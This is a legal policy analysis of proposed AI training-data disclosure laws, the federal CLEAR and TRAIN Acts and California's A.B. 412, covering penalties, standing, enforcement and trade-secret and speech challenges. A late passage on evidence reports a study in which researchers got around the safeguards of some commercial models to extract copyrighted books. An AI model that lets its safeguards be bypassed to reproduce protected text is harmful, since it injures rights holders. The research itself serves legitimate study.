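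But a judge can award far more than the minimum, so the cap has a purpose on either reading. Counting missing notices fits the Act's wording better, and courts often resolve doubts about a penalty in the defendant's favor. Even then, it is unclear whether a second owner who sues over the same missing notice can obtain another $5,000.

The works list in *Bartz* shows how much the penalty depends on this word. Suppose a developer trained one model on all 482,460 books and filed no notice. The table compares the possible penalties with statutory damages for infringing the same books. Those damages range from $200 to $150,000 per work, and the minimum is ordinarily $750.

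| What the developer might owe | Amount |
|---|---|
| Minimum penalty, counting the missing notice | $5,000 |
| Minimum penalty, counting each work, if there were no cap | About $2.4 billion |
| Most it could owe in penalties in one year | $2.5 million, or $5.18 per work |
| Statutory damages at $750 per work | About $362 million |
| Statutory damages at $150,000 per work | About $72 billion |
| What Anthropic agreed to pay in *Bartz* | $1.5 billion |

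Without the cap, the minimum penalty would be about 965 times the capped amount. Even if courts count each omitted work separately, a developer reaches the annual cap after 500 works and pays no more that year for omitting another million.

The cap covers penalties "imposed" in a year, which suggests that it depends on the date of the judgment rather than the date of the failure to file. If courts counted penalties per work and 600 owners of one work each won in the same year, the first 500 penalties would use up the cap. The other 100 owners could still get court orders and legal fees.

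### Paying instead of disclosing

A developer that expects infringement suits may find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to file a notice, which would give copyright owners a list of the works it used. Suppose it copied 100,000 books without permission, and all the owners registered them early enough to claim statutory damages. At $750 per book, losing an infringement case would cost $75 million.

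If filing raised the developer's chance of losing that case by more than 3.3 percentage points, the expected cost of filing would exceed the maximum penalty for a full year. If the penalty were $5,000, an increase of 1 in 15,000 would be enough. These figures also assume that someone is certain to sue over the missing notice, which overstates the benefit of filing.

AI developers can lose infringement cases over training data. In the first appellate ruling on AI training and fair use, the Third Circuit affirmed that Ross Intelligence infringed Thomson Reuters's legal summaries by training a competing research tool on them, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. But even a developer with a strong fair use defense might prefer paying a $5,000 penalty to filing, because matching a large dataset to the registration records would cost far more.

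However, a developer that doesn't file risks more than the minimum penalty. It might have to pay the owner's legal fees, which could easily exceed that penalty, and the court could still pressure it to file, so it would end up both paying and disclosing. In an infringement case, owners might use the missing notice as evidence that the developer knew its copying was unlawful, which could push damages toward the $150,000 maximum for willful infringement. A company with auditors, public shareholders and government customers would also find it hard to defend an open breach of federal law. An obscure developer with few assets has less to lose.

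The CLEAR Act's penalty also gives developers little reason to hurry, because a notice three years late can cost the same as one three days late. By contrast, in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a US Supreme Court case about a 1986 law on reporting hazardous chemicals, the plaintiffs sought $25,000 per day for each violation. A daily penalty and a cap tied to the developer's revenue would make filing the cheaper choice for more companies.

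### Stopping the use of a work

Before training, a developer can obey an order to stop using a work by removing the file from its dataset. Once a model has trained on the work, the work's influence is spread across the model's numerical values, and the developer usually can't remove it reliably without retraining the model on data that excludes the work.

The order would apply to using the work "in the manner described in subsection (b)", meaning in connection with training or releasing a model. A developer would say that it stopped using the work when training ended and could keep selling the finished model. If that is right, the order would do little except prevent further training on the work. An owner would answer that the developer is still releasing the model while customers can get it, and must withdraw the model until it files. That argument is reasonable given the word "release".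 Still, judges weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest before granting an injunction, and might refuse to shut down a product with millions of users because its developer failed to report one song.

If a court did accept the owner's reading, this would be the strongest remedy in the bill, because a developer facing the withdrawal of a popular model would almost certainly file. The order would last until the developer submitted the required notice, which must cover every registered work in the dataset, not just the plaintiff's. A songwriter with one registered song could therefore force a developer to disclose several million works. A developer that disobeyed the order would be in contempt of court, and the cap on civil penalties would not limit fines for contempt.

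Filing would end the order even if the developer had copied the work from a pirate library. The developer could keep the copied file and the model unless the owner also sued for infringement. By contrast, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025) reports that the *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy both the original and the copied files.

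### Late, incomplete and false notices

A developer that files late, but before anyone sues, can argue that it is no longer "without" a notice. The copyright owner can reply that the bill sets a deadline, so a late notice doesn't meet the requirement. Two federal appeals courts disagreed about a similar question under the 1986 chemicals law. The Supreme Court took *Steel Co.* to resolve the disagreement, but decided the case on standing to sue instead.

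It is also unclear whether an incomplete notice counts as no notice. The chemicals law let citizens sue a company that failed to "complete and submit" its form. The CLEAR Act mentions only submitting, so a developer could argue that a notice with gaps is still a notice. But the notice must summarize "each" registered work, so one that omits a novel doesn't meet the requirement for that novel's owner. The owner should be able to sue, because otherwise a developer could list ten works out of a million and avoid being sued over the rest.

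Counting each omitted work as a separate instance would be hard on honest developers, because the bill has no exception for reasonable mistakes. If a dataset has 1 million registered works and a careful developer finds 99% of them, the 10,000 it misses would take it to the annual cap, the same penalty as for a developer that filed nothing. Congress could avoid this by protecting developers that make a reasonable search and correct an omission within, say, 60 days of learning of it.

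The bill has no penalty for false entries, but another federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to the government about something material. A developer that files a notice and deliberately omits its pirated books risks prosecution under that law. A developer that wants to hide its data may be safer filing nothing, because it is harder to prosecute if it has made no false statement.

### Whether an owner has standing

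Even when Congress passes a law allowing someone to sue, Article III of the Constitution requires a plaintiff in federal court to have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court's decision would probably remedy. A copyright owner suing under the CLEAR Act could have trouble showing both an injury and a remedy.

The leading case on injury is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealership refused to sell to him. The US Supreme Court let 1,853 of these people sue over the inaccurate alerts because the agency had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the alerts about them had stayed in the agency's files. The agency might also have broken the law in handling those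 files, but the Court held that a legal violation without real harm is not enough to sue.

A developer would argue that a missing notice harms nobody either. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) notes that *TransUnion* also limited suits over "informational injuries", in which people did not get information the law entitled them to. But the Court distinguished laws that require public disclosure, such as the one in *FEC v. Akins* (1998), where it had allowed voters to sue over information that should have been public. The CLEAR Act's notices go into a public database, so a copyright owner's position is closer to that of the voters.

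A copyright owner who sues would still have to show that the missing information affected her, perhaps by preventing her from negotiating a license. The developer's best answer is that she must already know it used her work, because she couldn't have sued otherwise. She might reply that a notice would also tell her where the developer got its copy, but that reply works only if the Register's rules require notices to include that detail.

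*Steel Co.* is the main obstacle to showing that a court could remedy the plaintiff's injury. A small Chicago manufacturer had failed to file its chemical reports since 1988. It filed them after an environmental group warned that it would sue, and the group then sued. The Court ruled that the group had no standing. The penalties would go to the Treasury, not the group, and a plaintiff can't sue just to recover the cost of suing. An order about future reports would not make up for the late ones.

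An owner under the CLEAR Act would have the same problem, since the penalties go to the Copyright Office. Her case is stronger if the developer still hasn't filed when she sues, because the Court said an injunction could remedy a continuing violation. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), it added that penalties paid to the government can help a plaintiff by deterring an ongoing violation.

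Owners would therefore have an incentive to sue without warning, because a developer who was first asked about a missing notice could file it and probably escape the penalty. The chemicals law required plaintiffs to give 60 days' warning before suing, but the CLEAR Act does not.

A ruling on 4 December 2026 gives copyright owners limited help with standing. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it removed authors' names and other copyright information from their articles before training ChatGPT on them. A trial judge dismissed the case because the sites had not shown "any actual adverse effects", as quoted in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Copyright Suit By 2 News Websites, For Now*. She also ruled that they had no standing to seek an order removing their articles from ChatGPT. In a similar suit, another judge ruled that The Intercept had standing because the harm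 resembled an ordinary copyright injury, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc v Open AI Inc* (2025).

The Second Circuit has revived the Raw Story case by two votes to one. *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the majority found standing because OpenAI allegedly made unauthorized copies while removing the information. The court left open whether the removal is itself an injury. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, as Raw Story (2026) acknowledged.

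This reasoning fits the CLEAR Act poorly, because a developer doesn't copy anything by failing to file. The dissenting judge argued that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if the copyright information had stayed attached. A developer could likewise argue that its copying would have done the same harm if it had filed a notice. An owner who had licensed the work would have an even weaker case, because she agreed to the copying.

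Congress could strengthen owners' standing by copying the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that these plaintiffs have standing because the government has in effect assigned them part of its claim. That reasoning does not apply to owners under the CLEAR Act, who sue in their own names and get no share of the penalty. Giving them a share of the government's claim would probably help, although some judges doubt that the Constitution allows private people to enforce the law for the government.

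### Why no agency enforces the bill

Under the chemicals law, the Environmental Protection Agency could seek criminal, civil or administrative penalties, and states could sue too, so enforcement did not depend on private suits. The CLEAR Act allows penalties only in a copyright owner's lawsuit. If no owner has standing, no one, including the Justice Department, can collect them.

One likely reason is that the Copyright Office is poorly suited to the job. It registers works and advises Congress, but has no staff of investigators. Its position within the Library of Congress and the dispute over whether the president can remove the Register would also give developers grounds to challenge any penalty it imposed. The Federal Trade Commission, which already acts against deceptive business practices, would be a more natural choice.

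An agency could demand a developer's records before anyone knew which works the developer had used, and could act for copyright owners who can't afford a lawyer. In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court gave another reason to prefer public enforcement, writing that private plaintiffs "are not accountable to the people" and that enforcement priorities belong to the executive branch. But an administration friendly to AI companies might choose not to enforce the law. Allowing both public and private enforcement, as the chemicals law did, would protect owners better than either one alone.

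### How an owner would know to sue

Private enforcement is circular because a copyright owner has to know that a developer used her work before she can sue it for not disclosing that use. Raw Story and AlterNet had a similar problem when they sued OpenAI. The company had not published its training data, so they relied on "approximations" of it, according to Patently-O's *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024).

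The circularity matters less when a developer files nothing. Anyone could see in the public database that a well-known model had no notice. The owner of a widely copied book could then argue that the training data probably included it, perhaps citing technical tests of the model. If a judge let the case proceed, the owner could demand the developer's records. If the developer filed a notice as a result, every other owner could check it for their own works.

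A developer that files a long notice but leaves some works out is much harder to catch than one that ignores the bill completely. The owner of an omitted book won't find it in the database, but she would get the same result if the developer had never used the book.

Snell & Wilmer suggest that the clause "may function as a bounty" because the owner can recover legal fees while the Copyright Office collects the penalty. They also point out that an owner can win without showing that the use infringed copyright. Lawyers might therefore look for popular models without notices, find an owner whose work was probably in the data, and sue in the hope of a fee award.

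A copyright owner who sues and wins would receive none of the penalty money. At most, she would get a notice and her legal costs. Because the judge can refuse to award fees, she would also have to find a lawyer willing to risk not being paid. Large publishers and record labels could cover those fees more easily than individual artists. Small developers would also be vulnerable. A student who trained a model on a few registered songs would face the same $5,000 minimum as Google, and would need a lawyer to ask the judge to waive it.

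### How long an owner has to sue

The bill sets no time limit for these suits. The three-year limit on infringement suits covers claims under the copyright statute, and the CLEAR Act would be a separate law. One general federal rule allows four years for suits under statutes passed since December 1990, and another allows five years for suits to enforce civil penalties. A court might apply the five-year limit to the penalty and the four-year limit to the other remedies.

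An owner could lose her claim before discovering that a developer used her work. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that when the government sues for a penalty, the five-year limit runs from the violation, not from its discovery. If courts applied the same rule to owners, a developer that missed a filing deadline of 1 November 2027 could be safe from penalties after 1 November 2032. A novelist who learned of the use in 2033 would have to argue that the violation continued every day until the developer filed. Congress could make that argument unnecessary by starting the five years when the owner discovers, or reasonably should have discovered, the use.

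## Disclosure on request instead of public notice

The CLEAR Act would make developers publish a list of the registered works they used. Two other bills, the TRAIN Act now before Congress and California's A.B. 412, would require a developer to answer only when an owner asks about her own works. A.B. 412 stalled in August 2026.

Answering a request is much easier for a developer than publishing a list, mainly because the owner can supply the picture or text that the registration record lacks. The developer can then search its dataset for copies of that work, instead of comparing everything in the dataset with millions of registration records. But the owner can only ask developers she has heard of, and she has to ask each one separately.

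### The TRAIN Act

The U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025) would let a copyright owner get a subpoena, an order to hand over documents, without first filing a lawsuit. The House bill of the same name (2025) has the same terms. Its sponsors introduced it as H.R. 7209 on 22 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *New House Bill on AI Transparency Aims to Pull Back the Curtain*.

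Under the TRAIN Act, the legal or beneficial owner of a copyright, or anyone she authorized, could ask the clerk of any federal district court for the subpoena. A novelist who had transferred her copyright in return for royalties would therefore qualify, as would a collecting society acting for a songwriter, though both might be unable to sue under the CLEAR Act. The TRAIN Act also covers unregistered works, so a blogger or a French publisher could use it without registering anything.

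The copyright owner would have to swear that she has "a subjective good faith belief" that the developer trained the model on at least part of one of her works. She would also swear that she wants the records to find out whether it did, and that she will use them only to protect her rights. If the papers were in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena without checking whether she had good grounds for her belief. A judge would get involved only if one side complained.

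The sponsors borrowed this procedure from a 1998 law that lets copyright owners subpoena internet companies for the names of suspected pirates. In 2005 a federal appeals court suggested, without deciding, that the 1998 law may invade the courts' power by making their clerks issue these subpoenas.

The developer would have to hand over copies of the owner's works from its training data, or records "sufficient to identify with certainty" which ones it used. This is stricter than the CLEAR Act's "sufficiently detailed summary", but the developer would not have to disclose where it got each copy. It would have to respond "expeditiously", but the bill sets no deadline in days. The bill also doesn't require developers to keep training records. Ordinary subpoena rules cover only documents that exist, so a developer that had already deleted its dataset might have nothing to produce.

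A developer that refused could be in contempt of court. In a later infringement suit, the court would also presume that the developer had copied the work unless it proved otherwise, but the developer could still argue fair use. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), Meta didn't dispute that it had reproduced the books of the 13 authors who sued it in *Kadrey v. Meta*, and it still won on fair use. For a developer that expected the same result, contempt would be a greater risk than the presumption.

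The owner could not show the copies or records to anyone else "without proper authorization or consent", but the bill doesn't specify whose. Read literally, the rule would stop her from showing the records to her own lawyer, which the sponsors can't have intended. It is less clear whether she could attach them to a public court filing. Since the ban covers only the documents, she could probably still tell other photographers that the developer had used her pictures.

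If an owner requested a subpoena in bad faith, the developer could ask the court to penalize her under the federal rule on abusive court filings. That rule generally gives the filer 21 days to withdraw a filing before the other side can seek a penalty, and it limits the penalty to what is needed to deter a repeat. An owner who was honestly mistaken would face no penalty.

### California's A.B. 412

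Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced A.B. 412 in February 2025. Until June 2026, the bill would have required developers to document every registered work they knew they had used, according to the amendment history in CalMatters' *AB 412* (2026). She dropped that requirement at a hearing on 8 June, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026). The digest in the Judiciary Committee's later analysis still describes the requirement.

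The final text, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), requires a developer to keep records only of the requests it receives. The developer must keep these records for as long as the model is used commercially in California or available there for commercial use, plus five years.

The bill covers roughly the same works as the CLEAR Act. An owner would make a request through the developer's website, giving proof of identity, a signature and registration numbers. Within 30 days, the developer would have to search its training data for exact or substantially similar copies, including cropped and resized ones, and send the owner a list of what it found. The developer could not require the owner to submit a copy good enough to train a model on, so making a request would not mean giving it new training material. An owner could make one request per quarter about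 each model, covering any number of works.

EFF's objection that developers can't check web data against registration records is much weaker here, because the owner supplies the registration number. The remaining technical dispute is how well software can find copies. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told the June hearing that researchers had published the basic method in 1993 and that storage companies already sell products based on it. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that a digital fingerprint has to match only one work but still match it after changes, so some errors are unavoidable. Both points are right, and the bill addresses the risk of error partly by requiring a good-faith search "reasonably calculated" to be accurate and complete. But it doesn't clearly protect a developer that searches properly and still misses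 a picture.

An owner who got no answer could sue for $1,000 per violation or her actual losses, whichever was greater, plus legal fees. Each day after the 30-day deadline would be a separate violation, so a reply 90 days late could cost the developer $90,000. Unlike the CLEAR Act's penalties, the money would go to the owner. But she would have to warn the developer 30 days before suing, and it would owe nothing if it answered in that time. A developer could therefore ignore requests without penalty until an owner threatened to sue.

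The bill exempts models that universities or government bodies develop and use only for noncommercial research, and models for operating aircraft. It also exempts a model if the developer owns every registered work in the training data or has a license to train on it. The broadest exemption is for models trained only on datasets that anyone can get for free. An image generator trained on a public collection of web pictures would qualify even if no photographer had agreed to have their pictures included, and the photographers would have to search the collection themselves. A developer that added a single private dataset would lose this exemption, so few large commercial models would qualify.

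As a state bill, A.B. 412 also faced the objection that federal copyright law overrides it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought the bill did not create a right equivalent to copyright, since it would give owners no control over copying. The committee was less sure whether the bill conflicted with the aims of federal law, which already has its own subpoena procedure. The TRAIN Act avoids this problem because Congress would be amending its own statute.

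On 13 August the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SENATE Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) listed the bill as held in committee. The two-year session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

### A photographer with 200 pictures

Suppose Nadia Brandt has registered 200 photographs as a group. A company trains an image generator on 2 billion pictures, including 60 of hers. The table shows how each bill would work for her, assuming the company complies.

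| | CLEAR Act | TRAIN Act | A.B. 412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Brandt does | Searches the public database | Swears a declaration and has a subpoena delivered to each developer | Sends a form to each developer |
| What it costs her | Registration | Court and delivery costs, and perhaps a lawyer, but no registration | Registration and her time |
| What the developer does | Tries to identify every registered work among 2 billion pictures | Looks for her pictures and hands over copies or records | Looks for her pictures and sends a list within 30 days |
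| What she learns | Which of the 60 the developer managed to match to a record | Which of the 60 it found, perhaps with the copies themselves | Which of the 60 it found |
| Who else learns | Everyone | Nobody may see the records without consent | Anyone she tells |

The CLEAR Act would be the easiest for Brandt to use, but she might learn the least from it because photographs are hard to match to registration records. Under the other two bills, the developer could compare her pictures directly with those in its training data if she sent copies or showed where to find them.

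Disclosure on request would also make errors manageable. Comparing 200 photographs with 2 billion pictures takes 400 billion comparisons. If the software wrongly matched one pair in 10 billion, it would produce 40 false matches, which an employee could check in an hour. The developer could reuse the fingerprints of its own pictures for later requests, so the computing cost per request would be small. Checking identities and handling legal papers would cost more. If 50,000 photographers each sent a subpoena, publishing one list might be cheaper.

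Brandt's costs also depend on how many developers she asks. If 30 companies sold image generators, she would need 30 subpoenas under the TRAIN Act or at least 30 forms under A.B. 412. She would probably never ask a three-person startup she had not heard of, but a search of the CLEAR Act's database could reveal its notice. Researchers, journalists and other photographers could use the database too. Under the TRAIN Act, each photographer would have to make her own request, even if the developer had already given someone else the same collection's records.

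### The Register's testimony

At the Senate hearing on 12 May 2026, the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, called it a "critically important goal" for owners to know when developers train on their works, ARL reported. When Senator Peter Welch asked her about the TRAIN Act, which he sponsors, she called it "a very creative idea" and "an alternative approach", according to the transcript in his *Welch Highlights Bills to Support Farmers, Protect Creators* (2026). She said much of the debate over ordinary disclosure laws had been about how much detail to require.

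The TRAIN Act largely avoids that debate because a developer would identify only the works of the person asking. Perlmutter praised the idea but also wanted to consider "all options on the table", so she did not endorse the bill over its rivals. IPWatchdog reported no response from her to Schiff's remarks on the CLEAR Act.

Perlmutter's written testimony doesn't name either bill or discuss public notices. She listed transparency among the AI issues that Congress was considering, but not among the changes she considered ripe for legislation. She also restated her Office's view that fair use depends on facts such as which works a developer used and where it got them. A reply under the TRAIN Act or A.B. 412 would settle which of an owner's works the developer used, but it need not show where the developer got them.

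### Grounds for a sworn belief

To get a subpoena under the TRAIN Act, a copyright owner must swear that she believes her work was used to train a model. Owners usually can't see the training data, so the bill requires only an honest belief, and the word "subjective" suggests that the belief need not even be reasonable. A careful owner will still want some evidence before swearing to it.

The best evidence is often a public dataset. If a developer has named one, perhaps in its summary under California's A.B. 2013, the owner can search it for her work. Bauer-Kahan described a demonstration in which a nonprofit searched public datasets for pictures of legislators and got an answer instantly. A match gives the owner good reason to ask the developer, though it doesn't prove that the developer trained on the work, since developers filter public datasets before using them.

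If the developer has named no dataset, researchers can test the finished model. One kind of test, membership inference, tries to determine whether a text was in the training data. A model usually predicts the next word more accurately in a text it was trained on than in a similar text it wasn't trained on. But it also predicts clichés and simple prose well, so accurate predictions alone are weak evidence that it was trained on a text. Stronger tests estimate how well models predict the same text with and without training on it.

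Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA, one of the strongest such tests, on an unusually large scale. They trained more than 4,000 language models, the largest with 1 billion parameters, on different samples of web text, so they knew exactly which texts each model had been trained on. They then measured how often the test ranked a text from the training data above one that was not in it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1.

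When the models went through their training data once, as is common in large training runs, the scores ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on the model's size. The largest model scored 0.553, barely better than guessing. Repetition made detection easier. One small model's score rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers trained it twice on half as much data.

Even with a score of 0.7, the test would put the wrong text first in three out of ten pairs, so it is far too unreliable to show that a developer used a particular novel. An outsider would do worse than the researchers, because she couldn't afford to train many copies of a commercial model and wouldn't know what data to give them. Combining results from hundreds of passages in the same book might produce stronger evidence. Some earlier studies reported scores of about 0.8, but they compared older texts from the training data with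 newer texts outside it, so their tests may have been detecting the age of the writing.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that earlier work had overstated the test's effectiveness. Under realistic conditions, including when few of the candidate items were in the training data, far fewer of its positive results were correct. Its scores were still useful for ranking items. A publisher with 10,000 titles could use the ranking to choose which books to ask about first, but it would be of little use to an author with one book.

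The other main test, extraction, checks whether a model will reproduce a text, and a positive result is much more convincing. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to get four commercial models to reproduce books (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

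| Model | Share of the book reproduced |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers had to get around the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models, but not those of the other two. They tested 11 books still under copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less of the text. They mostly picked books that an earlier study had found were heavily memorized by another model, so they would probably have recovered less of an ordinary novel. All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

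A model can't produce most of a novel word for word by chance, so J. K. Rowling could confidently swear that she believes her work was used in training. The test still wouldn't show whether the developer had used a licensed ebook, a pirated one or passages that fans had posted online. A failed test proves almost nothing, because a model can learn from a book without memorizing it and safeguards can block the output. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well membership inference detected it, so a copyright owner can't use one test to confirm the other.

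Extraction therefore works best for famous authors, who are also the most able to pay for a lawsuit. Hayes and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues tested only language models, so their results don't show whether either test would work for Brandt's photographs. She could instead argue that her pictures had been online for years and that the developer had copied a large part of the web. That would be enough for a subpoena if courts read "subjective" literally, but if they expect technical evidence, the TRAIN Act would be of little use to most owners.

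### What lawsuits bring out

Owners who file a lawsuit can already demand training records through discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. EFF argues that the many pending cases show owners have adequate remedies, but its example is content companies, which can afford to sue. Bauer-Kahan said at the June hearing that Taylor Swift could sue to find out whether a developer had used her albums, but the artists in the room could not.

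Discovery can reveal much more than a list of works. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, court filings showed that Meta had discussed licenses for books and research papers with several companies, then dropped the idea as "unreasonably expensive" and "incredibly slow". Senator Amy Klobuchar quoted those words in a question to the attorney Maxwell Pritt, printed in *Written Answers to Questions for the Record* (Pritt, 2025). According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Meta then turned to pirate libraries with the approval of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on avoiding the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying books.

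The CLEAR Act, the TRAIN Act and A.B. 412 would not require a developer to disclose any of this. Such evidence can matter a great deal because it may show that the company knew it was using pirated copies or that it could have bought a license. In discovery, a judge can also narrow excessive demands and punish a party that hides evidence. However, courts often keep the records confidential, so other copyright owners may learn little from them.

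The TRAIN Act and A.B. 412 would give owners a small part of this information before they decided whether to sue. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who chaired the June hearing, expected many owners to learn that developers had not used their works and decide not to sue. This would spare both sides the cost of a lawsuit. But neither bill requires a developer to swear that its answer is complete, so an owner who doubted a developer's denial would still have to go to court.

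## Whether forced disclosure violates trade secrets or free speech

A developer challenging the CLEAR Act in court would probably argue that a public list of training works takes its trade secrets without payment, and that the law forces it to speak. xAI is making both arguments against California's A.B. 2013, which requires only a general summary of training data. A federal judge refused to block that law in March 2026, and xAI has appealed.

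### The trade secret argument

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It can be a recipe, a customer list or a selection of public materials. The protection ends for good once the information becomes public. The argument against disclosure has four steps:

1. A developer's choice and mix of training data is a trade secret.
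2. Trade secrets are property, and the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation.
3. Publishing a secret destroys it, which amounts to taking it.
4. The government must therefore pay the developer or stop demanding the information.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) defends the first step most fully. The company argues that models differ largely because their data differs, and that rivals who learned its sources would immediately collect whatever they lacked. It says the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. Its employees sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets they need.

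A notice under the CLEAR Act would reveal much less than xAI wants to protect.

| What a developer may want to hide | What a list of registered works would reveal |
|---|---|
| Where it got its data | The titles, but not the seller or website unless the Register asks for it |
| How much data it used | The number of registered works, but not the total |
| The balance of text, images and audio | The balance among registered works only |
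| How it cleaned and filtered the data | Nothing directly |
| How heavily it weighted each work | Nothing |

A notice would never list judges' opinions or federal statutes, because copyright doesn't protect them. Yet one of xAI's own examples is that a developer might get an advantage by collecting legal material from the website Justia or the Government Publishing Office as well as from courts' own sites. xAI also mentions a collection of legal briefs, which would rarely appear in a notice because hardly anyone registers them.

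The trade secret argument is stronger for unusual material. A developer might discover that 3,000 out-of-print engineering manuals greatly improve its model's grasp of machinery. Every title is public, but no rival knows that the manuals are worth using, and courts have accepted that a new combination of public information can be a trade secret. A list could also reveal some filtering. If a developer names a public collection of 100,000 registered books but lists only 60,000 of them, a rival can see which ones it dropped or failed to match. Still, the 3,000 manuals would appear among perhaps 2 million other titles, with nothing to mark them as important.

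When a dataset is public, a developer has little to claim as a trade secret. Anyone can download the contents, so the only possible secret is that the developer used them. If the developer has already named the dataset in a European or Californian filing, that use is no longer secret either.

### How the Supreme Court treated Monsanto's filings

The leading case on the other three steps is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to submit health and safety research to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell its pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency publish much of this research and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that disclosure destroys them. But whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted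 each study.

Publishing studies submitted between 1972 and 1978 would be a taking, because federal law at the time let companies mark trade secrets and guaranteed their confidentiality. Publishing later studies would not be a taking, because Monsanto knew the rules and submitted its research in return for permission to sell. Publishing studies from before 1972 would not be one either, because the government had made no express promise of confidentiality, and a general law against officials leaking trade secrets did not amount to such a promise.

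Developers that trained models after the CLEAR Act passed would have known about the disclosure requirement beforehand, as Monsanto did after 1978. For older models, they could argue that they collected their data when trade secret law protected it. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks the retroactive reach of California's law could strengthen a takings claim for this reason. But Congress never promised developers to keep their training data confidential, and the Court put great weight on such a promise in *Monsanto*.

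Developers have two good replies. First, Monsanto got a license to sell a dangerous product in return, whereas nobody needs a license to release a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a comparable benefit. Second, in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

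xAI goes further and argues that destroying a secret is automatically a taking, whatever the company expected. It relies on a 2021 decision about a California rule that let union organizers onto farms. That is a stretch, because *Monsanto* concerned actual trade secrets and the Court did consider expectations.

Even a developer that won on all these points probably couldn't stop the CLEAR Act from making its list public. In *Monsanto*, the Court refused to block disclosure because the company could sue the United States for compensation afterwards. A developer could do the same under the CLEAR Act, but it would have to prove how much value the notice had destroyed.

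### What a confidentiality clause could cover

The bill requires the public database to contain "each notice" and has no exception for trade secrets. The Register could avoid asking for sensitive facts, but apparently couldn't withhold them once they were in a notice. By contrast, California's S.B. 53, which covers the safety of the most advanced models, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and keeps them out of the state's own reports. Sokhansanj describes these protections as a safety valve.

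A clause in the CLEAR Act could keep titles, authors and registration numbers public while keeping license prices, quantities and the source of each copy confidential. The source often matters most to copyright owners in court, so the clause should let them see it for their own works.

Congress could instead protect the list as a whole by letting people search the database but not download it. A novelist could look up her registration number, but a rival developer would have to try some 22 million numbers from the Copyright Office's bulk file to reconstruct the list. The Office could also limit how many searches anyone makes. These restrictions would hinder researchers who want to study entire datasets. But an unlimited right to redact would be worse, because a developer could mark every title as secret and the Office has no staff to check.

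### The speech argument

The First Amendment protects a speaker's choice of what not to say, including facts. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of their money reached charity. A developer would argue that a notice is likewise a statement it would rather not make. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

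If courts always applied that test, ingredient labeling requirements would be hard to defend. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require the missing information. Under *Zauderer*, the government can require a business to state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

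*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows the limits of the *Zauderer* exception. California required licensed pregnancy centers that opposed abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held that the exception did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed centers to disclose that they were unlicensed, in as many as 13 languages. The Court struck down that rule too, because the state had shown only a hypothetical need for it and it was unduly burdensome. But the majority said it was not questioning ordinary factual disclosures about commercial products.

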